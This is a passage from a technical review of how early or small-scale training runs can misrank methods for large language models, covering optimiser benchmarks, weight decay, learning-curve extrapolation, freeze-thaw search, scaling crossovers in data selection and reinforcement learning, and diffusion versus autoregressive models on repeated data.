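Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found similar reversals in an independent benchmark of about 2,900 trained models. On a 124-million-parameter model with small batches, six optimisers beat AdamW in the shortest runs, and a version of Muon ranked first. In longer runs, AdEMAMix, which keeps an additional slow-moving average of past gradients, took the lead, and AdamW moved up the ranking. On a 720-million-parameter model, SOAP beat AdamW in runs up to the conventional length but did worse in longer ones. Sophia, which an earlier paper had presented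 as twice as fast as AdamW, could beat it in runs of 8,000 steps but fell well behind with longer training.

Some of these reversals may reflect settings tuned for shorter runs. Semenov and colleagues usually tuned each optimiser at about the conventional length and kept the settings for longer runs. When they retuned for the longest runs, SOAP and the Muon variant narrowed the gap to AdEMAMix. A team that tunes on short runs and then scales up will have the same problem, which comes from its settings and not necessarily from the method.

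### Regularisation

Weight decay is a form of regularisation that restrains the model's weights. In these language-model experiments, stronger weight decay did better early, although one might expect restraint to hurt early and help later. Semenov and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.5 gave better results than the usual 0.1 at every training length they tried except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens. It was still ahead at 8.4 billion, so even a proxy run of half the full length would have led to the wrong choice. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern within single runs, where a different weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first and then level off too high.

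Everett and Qiu interpret weight decay as another kind of memory. It shrinks the weights at every step, which gradually erases the effect of earlier updates, and a higher value erases that effect sooner. Long runs do better with slower forgetting. In their experiments, the best total weight decay over a run grew roughly with the square root of the run's length, so the best amount per step fell by about the same factor. A run 16 times as long should use about a quarter as much per step.

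### Batch size, model size and tuning

A proxy run on one or two processors often uses smaller batches than the full run, and that can change the ranking even at the same number of tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, which are especially bad for optimisers such as Lion and Signum. These use only the sign of each number in their update, and noise can easily flip a sign. Semenov and colleagues found that both did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but beat AdamW in short runs with batches of 131,000 tokens.

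Batch size may also explain why the two benchmarks disagree about the best optimiser. Semenov and colleagues ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above MARS. After an initial investigation, Wen and colleagues attributed most of the discrepancy to batch size, because their own batches all had at least 400,000 tokens. They also tuned the learning rates more extensively.

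Tuning alone can reverse a ranking. Wen and colleagues made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast by choosing a better learning rate than the one in a widely copied recipe. That speedup is as large as those that inventors of new optimisers had claimed over AdamW. Settings also don't carry over well between optimisers. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a researcher who tries Lion with AdamW's settings will underrate it. The same could happen to any new method tested with the settings of the method it is meant to replace, and training it for longer wouldn't necessarily help.

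With every optimiser properly tuned, Wen and colleagues found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and that the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disputed the shrinkage. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the model according to rules they had partly derived from theory. Muon, SOAP and the related optimiser Shampoo then kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With incorrect scaling the advantage quickly disappeared. So the shrinkage that Wen and colleagues measured may come from how they chose settings for the larger models. (Reversals across model size are a subject of their own.)

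Qiu and colleagues also point out that loss falls so slowly with added compute in language-model training that a 2 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in compute. This point helps to reconcile the evidence with the one-epoch study, because a reversal that Egele and colleagues would have counted as a negligible loss of accuracy could waste a large part of a pretraining budget. On the other hand, a developer who picks the second-best optimiser still gets a model that performs almost as well. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the conventional training length, the average score on ten standard tests was 67.2 per cent with AdamW and 67.0 per cent with Muon.

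### From supervised training to reinforcement learning

So far the early and late measurements have come from the same kind of training. Developers of reasoning models usually start with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a checker rewards correct answers. Different teams often run the two stages, and the first team picks the model with the best score at the end of its own stage.

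In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether that model is also the best one to hand over to the next stage. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters through both stages and measure them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the supervised score explained 43 per cent of the variation in the final score. If the two scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, the model with the better supervised score in a randomly chosen pair finishes behind the other about 27 per cent of the time. This is the closest figure to a reversal rate in any of these studies. It applies to models from one family that differed in the amount of data, the number of passes over it and the learning rate.

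In some of the reversals, more passes over the same solutions kept raising the supervised score but not the score after reinforcement learning. With a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the supervised score improved for up to four passes, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. With a Qwen model, supervised training raised the score well above the base model's, but the final result got worse. Choosing the shortest worked solutions also raised the supervised score faster than choosing at random, but led to a significantly lower score after reinforcement learning.

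This happens because the second stage used a version of reinforcement learning in which a model learns from a problem only if at least one of its attempts succeeds. A model that has practised a narrow set of solutions many times may do better on its first attempt but have fewer alternatives if that attempt fails. Kang and colleagues therefore looked for measurements that reflect this, including the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, and its loss on worked solutions it had not seen, which rises when a model has merely memorised its training examples. These predicted the final result much better, explaining up to 50 percentage points more of the variation.

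Researchers can improve the early measurement without lengthening the first stage. More supervised training would have made the original score more misleading, because the extra passes raised the score while reducing how much the model could gain later.

### Which early rankings hold

Early rankings reliably separate methods that work from methods that don't. In the one-epoch study, one hundredth of a run was enough to do this. Much of the computing time that pruning saves comes from dropping the methods that don't work.

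Early rankings can also hold among good candidates, if the team has tuned each one for a long run and the full run is not much longer. After Semenov and colleagues retuned their optimisers for 16.8 billion tokens, doubling the training length left the ranking unchanged. Going from 124 million to 210 million parameters hardly changed it either. For most optimisers, the peak learning rate chosen on short runs was still best in runs eight times as long. Semenov and colleagues judged each rate by a complete run with its own decay, which the procedures that Wu and colleagues studied did not do.

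Early rankings are least reliable for settings that affect how quickly a run settles or forgets, such as the learning-rate decay schedule, the weight decay, the length of an optimiser's memory and the number of passes over a small dataset. In the experiments above, short runs favoured heavier weight decay, shorter memory, and linear rather than cosine learning-rate decay. Early rankings can even put the wrong method first when the optimisers being compared have different kinds of memory, or when training continues in a later stage.

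For familiar settings, the error is regular enough to correct. A team that knows the square-root rule for weight decay can find the best value on a short run and lower it for the long one. A newly invented training method has no such rule until somebody has trained it and its rivals at several lengths.

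## Predicting a finished run from its beginning

A team testing a new training method can't look up how the method's early scores relate to its final ones, but it has the first part of the learning curve. In the two-curve example, successive halving didn't account for the slow method catching up. Extrapolation turns such trends into forecasts that a pruning rule can use.

The team first chooses a family of curves. A common choice is c + a·t^(−b), where t is the amount of training, c is the loss that the run approaches, a is how far the loss is above c after one unit of training, and b controls how fast that gap shrinks. The team then finds the values of a, b and c that best fit the losses so far, and predicts the final loss from the curve's value at the end of a full run.

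On such a curve, each tripling of training brings an improvement that is a fixed fraction of the previous one, so scores at 1, 3 and 9 units are enough to predict later losses with simple arithmetic. The slow method's loss fell from 4.800 to 3.955 to 3.467, improvements of 0.845 and 0.488, so the fraction is 0.577. The next two triplings should therefore bring improvements of 0.282 and 0.163, for a loss of 3.022 at 81 units. The slow method reaches exactly that loss, which is lower than the fast method's 3.111.

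An extrapolator has to estimate its own error correctly, as well as the final score, because the decision to stop a run depends on both. The usual rule is to drop a run if its probability of beating the best finished run is below some threshold, often 5 per cent. Suppose the best finished run has a loss of 3.111 and another is forecast to reach 3.178. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.03, the second run has about a 1 per cent chance of beating the first, and the team drops it. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the chance is 25 per cent, and the run continues.

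### Two curves that fit the same scores

The forecast of 3.022 was exact because the scores came from the formula 2.8 + 2t^(−0.5) without noise. A different formula, 3.1 + 1.7t^(−0.70), fits them almost as well.

| Units of training | 2.8 + 2t^(−0.5) | 3.1 + 1.7t^(−0.70) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.800 | 4.800 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 3.955 | 3.888 | 0.067 |
| 9 | 3.467 | 3.465 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 3.185 | 3.269 | −0.084 |
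| 81 | 3.022 | 3.178 | −0.156 |

One curve falls slowly towards a low limit, and the other falls quickly towards a higher one. The two nearly match over the first nine units, but at 81 units one is below the rival's 3.111 and the other is above it. If the scores contain noise of about 0.07, the team can't tell which formula is right, and so can't tell whether the slow method will beat the rival.

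Even less noise can erase the slow method's predicted lead, since the forecast rises to 3.111 if the score at 3 units is 0.034 too low and the other two are exact. The forecast magnifies errors because it depends on small differences between scores. Independent errors in the three scores typically produce a forecast error about 4.3 times as large. A lucky seed that lowers the whole curve by some amount shifts the forecast only by that amount. If the independent errors each have a standard deviation of 0.02, the forecast wrongly puts the slow method behind its rival roughly 15 per cent of the time.

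Recording more scores helps average out the noise, though the two formulas never differ by more than about 0.07 between 1 and 9 units. Training for longer separates the formulas better, but by 27 units the slow method has already overtaken the fast one, so the team no longer needs a forecast to see that it is competitive.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in scaling laws, the formulas that developers fit to small models to predict the loss of large ones. On synthetic data, they found two fits with errors within 1 per cent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the training range, the two fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four published sets of real training runs, the predictions of fits that matched the data at least as well as the one a standard procedure returned differed by factors of 14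 to 146.

The forecast in the two-curve example extends only nine times ahead, so predictions from different fits can differ less. But the remedy that Mlodozeniec and Frei propose applies to both cases. They compute the range of predictions from every fit that is nearly as good as the best one, rather than reporting a single curve.

### Averaging over many curves

An extrapolator can also base its decision on many curves at once. In *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015) introduced the version that later work builds on, which combines 11 families of curves in a weighted sum. They had reported in a 2014 workshop paper that a more standard way of averaging the families often selected a single imperfect curve with too much confidence.

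Their program draws a large sample of possible curves, favouring those that match the scores so far. It then calculates the probability that the finished run will beat the best one yet. If the sample gave equal weight to the two formulas in the table, the slow method would have about a 50 per cent chance of beating 3.111. That is far above a 5 per cent threshold, so the run would continue. A team that relied only on the second formula would drop the run.

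Domhan and colleagues applied the rule every 30 epochs and stopped a run when its predicted chance of setting a new record fell to 5 per cent. On small image-recognition tasks, this roughly halved the time automatic searches needed. One set of searches took 18 hours on average instead of 40. The final networks were about as good as those found without the rule. In one comparison, the test error was 17.2 per cent with the rule and 17.5 per cent without it.

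Domhan and colleagues did not count how many curves crossed, or how many of the stopped runs would have finished best. They say the stopped runs "converge slowly to mediocre results", but a run that converges slowly to an excellent result could look much the same at first. The timing of the checks may have protected some slow starters. The small convolutional networks trained for at most 100 epochs, so the first check came 30 per cent of the way through.

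The 95 per cent requirement should give slow starters a wide margin of safety, but only if the program's confidence estimates are accurate. Egele and colleagues found that the threshold hardly mattered, which suggests that these estimates are often inaccurate.

### Networks trained on synthetic curves

Drawing a good sample of curves can take more than a minute per forecast. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) replaced the sampling with LC-PFN, a neural network trained on 10 million artificial learning curves. Given the beginning of a real curve, it produces a probability distribution for each later score in less than a tenth of a second.

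Adriaensen and colleagues tested LC-PFN on 20,000 real curves, and its forecasts were generally at least as good as those from sampling. They then used it to stop runs with the same 95 per cent rule. On 45 of 53 tasks, the search reached the quality of full training two to six times faster, and on five others it was up to twice as fast.

It failed on the remaining three tasks, which all came from NAS-Bench-201, a collection of training runs for image classifiers. Adriaensen and colleagues think this is probably because these accuracy curves have an inflection point, so improvement speeds up for part of the run instead of slowing down. None of the artificial curves had a similar shape. A simpler rule, which stops a run after a set number of epochs without improvement, failed on the same three tasks. Adriaensen and colleagues did not count crossings in any of the benchmarks, but these three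 tasks are the best evidence here of what happens when real curves have a shape the extrapolator has not learned.

When Egele and colleagues tested a network of this type, it made the opposite mistake and stopped hardly any runs. That would protect slow starters but save almost no computing time. Whether such a network stops too many runs or too few seems to depend on how closely the real curves resemble its training data.

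A successor called FT-PFN also uses each run's settings and the partial curves of other runs. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Rakotoarison, Adriaensen and colleagues, 2024) compares it with an older method that averages the power-law curves predicted by five neural networks. With 400 observed scores from one benchmark, the mean squared errors were fairly close, at 0.005 for FT-PFN and 0.007 for the older method, on scores from 0 to 1.

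FT-PFN's uncertainty estimates matched its errors much better than the power laws' did. Rakotoarison and colleagues measured this with the log-likelihood, which is higher when a forecast gave more probability to what happened. FT-PFN scored 1.9 and the power laws scored −14.6, which means the power-law method gave almost no probability to some of the actual outcomes. Its typical error was small, but a pruning rule that relied on its uncertainty estimates could easily stop a run that would have finished best.

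The most recent version is *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, November 2026). Its network has less than a tenth as many parameters as FT-PFN and obtained similar results on three benchmarks. The paper also tests ICICLE on 86 tasks that involve choosing and fine-tuning an existing model, and reports its normalised regret, which is 0 if the search finds the best available result and 1 if it finds only the worst. ICICLE averaged 0.103 and the earlier system Quick-Tune averaged 0.133, even though Quick-Tune had trained on related tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement is 0.006 to 0.056.

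Fredsgaard and colleagues mention that standard pruning rules can stop "late bloomers", but they do not report how many of their test curves crossed or how many late winners ICICLE kept. Rakotoarison and colleagues do not report either number for FT-PFN.

### Pausing a run instead of dropping it

FT-PFN and ICICLE are components of freeze-thaw methods, which Swersky, Snoek and Adams introduced in *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2014). A freeze-thaw search trains one candidate for a single step, such as an epoch, and saves it. It then updates its forecasts for all the candidates, including paused and untried ones, and chooses one for the next step. The search never permanently discards a candidate, so it can in principle return to one that started slowly.

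Whether freeze-thaw returns to a paused run depends on its forecasts. The original method assumed that scores approach their limit along an exponential curve. According to Domhan and colleagues, the method worked for simpler models such as logistic regression but not yet for deep networks. Reinforcement learning can be even harder, because a run's score may fall sharply before it recovers. *Bayesian Optimization for Iterative Learning* (2019) illustrates how the exponential assumption would then lead freeze-thaw to abandon every run, including those with good settings.

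The choice of the next candidate also depends on how far ahead the search forecasts. Before each step, Rakotoarison and colleagues draw a random horizon and a random margin, then pick the candidate most likely to beat the current best score by that margin within that horizon. Suppose the slow method in the example has paused at 9 of 81 units, one unit is one step, and a fast run has already finished with a loss of 3.111. The slow method will need 33 more steps to beat that loss. If the search forecasts this correctly and the required margin is negligible, about 60 per cent of the random horizons are long enough for the slow method to qualify. A search that forecasts only one step ahead would predict a loss of 3.43 and leave the slow method paused.

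An earlier method, DyHPO, looks only one step ahead. *Supervising the Multi-Fidelity Race of Hyperparameter Configurations* (2022), which introduced it, is unusual in looking for crossings directly. It tracks what share of the top third of the selected configurations had been in the bottom two thirds at an earlier stage. This is close to counting slow starters, but it covers only the configurations that DyHPO kept training, so it leaves out any that DyHPO stopped too soon.

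Rakotoarison and colleagues gave each search 1,000 steps, enough for 20 full runs on most tasks. With so little training, freeze-thaw methods did better than Hyperband, ASHA and random search. This is good evidence that freeze-thaw methods use a small budget efficiently, at least when the candidates are different settings of the same method.

A search is less likely to resume a paused run if the run tests a new kind of training method. A paused run produces no new scores, so its forecast can improve only through what the search learns from other runs. If the candidates differ in learning rate, a run with a similar learning rate may continue and improve late, which would raise the forecast for the paused one. A method that works differently from all the other candidates has no similar run for the search to learn from, so its forecast may not improve.

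### Improvement that the early scores do not show

The slow starters discussed so far improve along a smooth curve, and the difficulty is identifying which curve. Some runs improve late without any sign of it in their early scores. The best-known example is grokking, which researchers first described in small networks learning arithmetic. The network memorises its training examples early, while its accuracy on new examples stays near chance. Much later, that accuracy rises quickly, sometimes to almost 100 per cent.

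Suppose that accuracy on new examples stays at 10 per cent for the first 60 of 100 epochs. A flat line fits these scores perfectly, so extrapolating from them gives a forecast of 10 per cent for the rest of the run. If the network is going to grok at epoch 70, each additional flat score before then only narrows the forecast around the wrong value. To predict the jump, a team would need another measurement that changes before the accuracy does.

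The choice of synthetic training curves can make this better or worse. Some of FT-PFN's training curves have a break after which improvement slows, stops or reverses, but none has a break after which it speeds up. Fredsgaard and colleagues added runs that collapse and runs that recover. By their published settings, about 2 per cent of ICICLE's training curves stay at or below their starting score for at least half the run, then jump up and stay up.

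ICICLE was therefore at least trained on examples of sudden late improvement. But it did no better overall than FT-PFN on the three benchmarks where Fredsgaard and colleagues compared them. Either such improvements are rare in those benchmarks or the extra examples did not help to predict them. None of the reported tests of LC-PFN, FT-PFN or ICICLE measures separately how well they predict grokking.

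In double descent, a milder exception to smooth improvement, a model's error rises for a while before falling again. Mohr and van Rijn's survey describes such curves as uncommon but notes that they occur especially in deep learning.

A planned change to the training can also break the trend. In the toy problem about learning rates, a curve fitted to the first 950 steps at the high rate would not predict the sharp fall in loss when the team cuts the rate for the last 50. The team can avoid this error because it knows the cut is coming and can check earlier runs with the same schedule.

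In *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly train their extrapolator on real learning curves from earlier tasks, partly to prevent premature stopping. An extrapolator trained this way could learn to predict late improvement if it was common in the earlier runs, but those runs would give it no such basis for predicting late improvement from a method unlike any of them.

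### The first 10 billion tokens

For language models, the beginning of the loss curve may be the worst part to extrapolate from. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected data on 485 pretrained models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Including checkpoints from partway through training made the predictions considerably more accurate than using only final losses. The exception was checkpoints from the very beginning of training, when the loss is more likely to spike or rise.

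They recommend discarding everything from the first 10 billion tokens. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, this reduced the average prediction error from more than 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. Cutting less gave noisier results in preliminary tests, and cutting more made little difference. To predict a model's final loss reliably from its own partial run, they needed up to about 30 per cent of the training.

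A team that decides before 10 billion tokens can't follow this advice, because it would have no data left to fit. Many proxy runs end before that point. At the conventional 20 tokens per parameter, a 500-million-parameter model finishes training at 10 billion tokens, and the 51-million-parameter model that Everett and Qiu trained would finish at about one billion.

However, the final loss of a finished short run may be much less erratic than a long run's loss after the same number of tokens, because the short run's learning rate has already decayed. Choshen and colleagues studied families whose largest models have more than 3 billion parameters, and smaller models may settle sooner. Their threshold applies to pretraining from scratch, while fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been through this phase, so a thirty-minute alignment run needs its own test of when the scores become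 informative.

Choshen and colleagues found that even the best predictions typically missed by about 4 per cent, roughly as much as the loss can vary between random seeds. In the two-curve example, the slow method's final loss is only 2.9 per cent lower than the fast method's. An error of 4 per cent could easily hide that difference, but the errors could also cancel out if the forecasts for both methods are wrong in the same direction. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too pessimistic in such cases, because it scores each prediction separately rather than scoring whether the predictions rank the better candidate first.

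### When a forecast helps a slow starter

Extrapolation is most likely to keep a slow-starting method from being stopped early when the method improves smoothly, its run is long enough to show the trend, and its curve resembles those the extrapolator was designed for. It can also help when the outcome is unclear, if the stopping rule lets uncertain runs continue. In the two-curve example, the team only needs to recognise at 9 units that both formulas are plausible and train the slow method for another 18 units, by which time it has taken the lead.

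Extrapolation is riskiest when the method includes too few kinds of curve, because the predicted range may then be narrow and exclude the true outcome. Requiring 95 per cent confidence does not prevent this error. If a run will improve suddenly after a long plateau, the prediction can be wrong despite high confidence and a large amount of early data.

The argument's third premise, that extrapolation and hedging do not repair the error of early pruning, is therefore too strong for extrapolation. Topollai and Choromanska's warmup formula had already shown that a forecast can work well in a familiar setting. The premise is more plausible for a new method whose learning curve has an unfamiliar shape. None of these studies measured how many such methods their extrapolators kept.

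## Methods that lose in small models and win in large ones

Many proxy runs train small models to completion, so their final results are known without extrapolation. The method that does best in these runs can still be the wrong choice for a larger run if there is a scaling crossover, meaning that the methods' ranking reverses as model size, data or compute grows.

If two methods change order during a run, a team can correct the ranking by training for longer. In a scaling crossover, both small runs may be complete, well tuned and repeated with plenty of seeds, and their ranking may be correct for small models. More work at the same size will only confirm that ranking. Linear and cosine learning-rate decay, whose ranking reversed between runs of one and eight times the conventional length, are an example already described. Other crossovers depend on model size, the amount of unique data or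 total compute.

### Choosing training data with small models

The most thorough test of small proxies concerns the choice of pretraining data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) assembled 25 datasets from text collections such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb, including versions with different filtering and mixing. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. The first seed ran for the full 100 tokens per parameter at every size, five times the conventional amount, while the other two stopped early at all sizes except the largest.

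For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 datasets, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the dataset that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The ranking at 150 million parameters was right for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A run at that size takes about 2 per cent of the compute of a billion-parameter run, so a team could screen all 25 datasets with roughly half the compute of one large run.

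If the scores at the two sizes roughly follow a joint normal distribution, agreement on 80 per cent of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. A team that always chose the top dataset in the small ranking would then get, on average, about 81 per cent of the best dataset's improvement over a typical one, using only 2 per cent of the compute per candidate.

A ranking at a single size can't be used to predict a crossover, because that would mean assuming the order stays the same at larger sizes. A scaling law fitted to several sizes could in principle predict one. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach. The standard version predicts a model's loss from its compute and then its accuracy from its loss. None of the eight led to better decisions than the single-size ranking did for the same compute. Part of the reason may be that the small models needed for the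 fit use compute that could have gone to one larger proxy model.

Magnusson and colleagues take the 80 per cent figure to mean that relatively few crossovers occur, but they also report that the trends they observed cross frequently. Both can be true if most of the crossings are between datasets of nearly equal quality, whose order depends largely on chance. Even at a billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds on most tests was up to 2 percentage points for some datasets. The 20 per cent of wrong decisions therefore includes both real crossovers and chance errors, in unknown proportions.

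A checkpoint from partway through a larger model's training was as good a guide as a finished smaller model that had used the same compute, so judging unfinished runs did no extra harm. When optimisers are compared, however, their curves can cross while the learning rate decays. Here all the candidates of a given size shared one optimiser and one schedule, so they probably gained about equally from the decay.

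The choice of test mattered much more. Rankings based on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, became reliable with about 100,000 times less compute than rankings based on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On two programming tests, the small models almost always failed, whatever their training data, so their scores did not help in choosing between datasets. When Magnusson and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to a correct program, instead of whether it wrote one, the share of correct decisions rose from near chance to about 80 per cent. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

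### Lower learning rates for proxy runs

DataDecide used the same settings for every dataset at a given model size. In practice, a developer tunes the settings of a large run to its data, and this can change which dataset is best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a web dataset called DCLM with a version that had more of the repetitive text removed. At one ordinary learning rate, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on the original, but at a slightly higher rate, also ordinary, it did better when trained on the version with less repetition.

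Wang and colleagues therefore define the best dataset as the one that gives the lowest loss after tuning for that dataset. In more than 20,000 training runs, they compared 23 datasets using small proxies and tuned target models of up to a billion parameters. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. With learning rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy they tested. On the same assumption as before, the share of pairs in the right order rose from at most 78 per cent to at least 88 per cent.

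They recommend proxy learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Models trained this way are poor, but only their order matters.

A single training step shows why the learning rate affects the order. The step lowers the validation loss by roughly

ηa − ½η²c

where η is the learning rate. The number a measures how well the direction of the step, which comes from the training data, matches the direction that would reduce the validation loss. The number c measures curvature. A step follows the slope at its starting point, and if the slope changes along the way, a long step overshoots. The table gives the result for two imaginary datasets.

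| Learning rate | Loss reduction with dataset A (a = 1.0, c = 4,000), in millionths | Loss reduction with dataset B (a = 0.9, c = 2,000), in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.0001 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 120 | 180 |

A wins at the lowest rate because its direction is better and overshooting is negligible, but at the highest rate it overshoots so much that B wins.

This explains why the ranking depends on the learning rate, but not why the ranking at the low rate should be the right one. If training were a single step and the team could tune the rate for each dataset, B would win by 203 millionths to 125. A real run takes thousands of steps, and its learning rate falls during training, so early overshooting presumably affects the final loss less than whether the model learns the right things from the data.

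Wang and colleagues analyze a simplified model that learns only how to combine fixed random features. They prove that if the model is wide enough and the learning rate low enough, two datasets rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide model. For actual language models, the evidence is the measured correlations.

The proxies trained at low learning rates were no larger than those trained at standard rates, so much of the disagreement between small and large models must have come from the proxies' settings rather than their size. Lowering the proxies' learning rate is less useful for comparing training methods that themselves change the learning rate or the optimiser. Wang and colleagues also tested it only on training that uses each example once.

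### Ceiling and speed in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning methods can differ both in how fast they improve and in where they level off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study the two separately. Most of their experiments trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the share of held-out problems it solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

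R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, and R(C) is the share it solves after C GPU-hours. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply R(C) rises. C_mid and B together describe the method's speed.

Suppose that two methods both start at 30 per cent and have a B of 1.5. The fast one has a ceiling of 55 per cent and a C_mid of 1,500 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 62 per cent and a C_mid of 3,000. (These numbers are invented.)

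| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 42.5% | 38.4% |
| 4,000 | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| 16,000 | 54.3% | 59.6% |

The slow method overtakes the fast one at about 4,700 GPU-hours. If their ceilings had been equal, the fast method would have stayed ahead at every budget.

Khatri and colleagues compared runs that limited the model's attempts to 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. The run with the longer limit improved more slowly but had a higher ceiling, and it eventually overtook the other on both the held-out problems and other tests. Longer attempts take more compute, so the model presumably gets fewer updates per GPU-hour, but it can also solve problems that need more working. Larger batches also did worse than smaller ones early on and overtook them later.

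These measurements came from single runs, but the learning rate was constant after a short warmup, so a run stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours is the same as a finished run of that length. A team that had completed two short runs would therefore also have picked the wrong limit.

The curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first half of each run predicted the reversal, and the forecast for the longer limit matched what happened in the second half. In their largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the score at 100,000. The accuracy of the forecast depended on choosing the right family of curves. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100 per cent, while the S-shaped curve put it at 64.5 per cent, close to where the run levelled off.

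This is good evidence against the premise that extrapolation can't save slow-starting methods from being dropped, at least when a team can complete half of the full run. It provides little evidence about much shorter trials. Khatri and colleagues usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits, because early scores in less stable runs often departed from the curve. They also disregard differences of less than 2 percentage points between ceilings, because three runs of the same recipe gave slightly different ceilings.

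Reversals may also be uncommon among variants of a good recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid the components of their final recipe one at a time, most variants reached about the same performance ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they reached it. A short run is a reasonable way to choose among such variants, since the faster one usually stays ahead.

### Diffusion and autoregressive models on repeated data

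The most striking apparent crossover is between autoregressive and masked diffusion language models. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In early comparisons, where the models were trained on each example only once, diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

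Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared diffusion and autoregressive models when text is scarce and the models read it many times. They trained 100 models of each kind, with between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes.

After one pass over 100 million tokens, at the best model size for a single pass, the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. Guessing at random from the vocabulary gives a loss of about 10.8, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing. With larger models and many more passes, the best diffusion model reached 3.55 and the best autoregressive one 3.71. The autoregressive models began to overfit after about 50 passes, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500.

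Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion catches up grows as the number of unique tokens to the power 2.17, so doubling the text multiplies it by 4.5 and ten times the text multiplies it by about 150. For 100 million tokens, their formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. That is more than 10,000 times the compute of the conventional approach, which would train a 5-million-parameter model for a single pass over the same text. A developer who compared the two kinds of model after one pass would have had no reason to expect a reversal.

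Their explanation is that diffusion hides different tokens on every pass, which gives the model a new prediction task each time, while an autoregressive model repeats the same task and ends up memorising the text. In support of this, autoregressive models that also trained on shuffled versions of the text, 16 orders in all, came close to the diffusion models' loss.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same kind of crossing in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The crossing came later with more or better text, and earlier in larger models. Adding noise to the autoregressive models' inputs and parameters helped, but they wrote that it "cannot close the gap".

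Two later studies closed this gap. Both earlier teams had used a weight decay of 0.1, a standard value when a model trains on each example only once. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 600 million parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. Averaged over six tests, the ordinary autoregressive model scored 46.8 per cent and the diffusion model 48.1. An autoregressive model with a weight decay of 0.5 scored 50.0, and one with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, scored 51.3.

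Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, then applied strong weight decay to both autoregressive (AR) and diffusion models. In models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens, the AR loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 and the diffusion loss from 3.60 to 3.48. They regard the results as comparable, because the diffusion figure is only an upper bound on the true loss. They say the earlier gap is "largely explained by insufficient AR regularization".

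The later evidence is more convincing because it comes from autoregressive models tuned for repeated data. In the original experiments, diffusion overtook autoregressive models whose settings were wrong for it. The single-pass comparison was still misleading, since diffusion trailed by 3.6 there but finished roughly level with the tuned autoregressive models. That comparison also hid the value of strong weight decay. In the language-model experiments described earlier, longer runs needed less weight decay per step, but runs that are longer because they repeat the same text need more.

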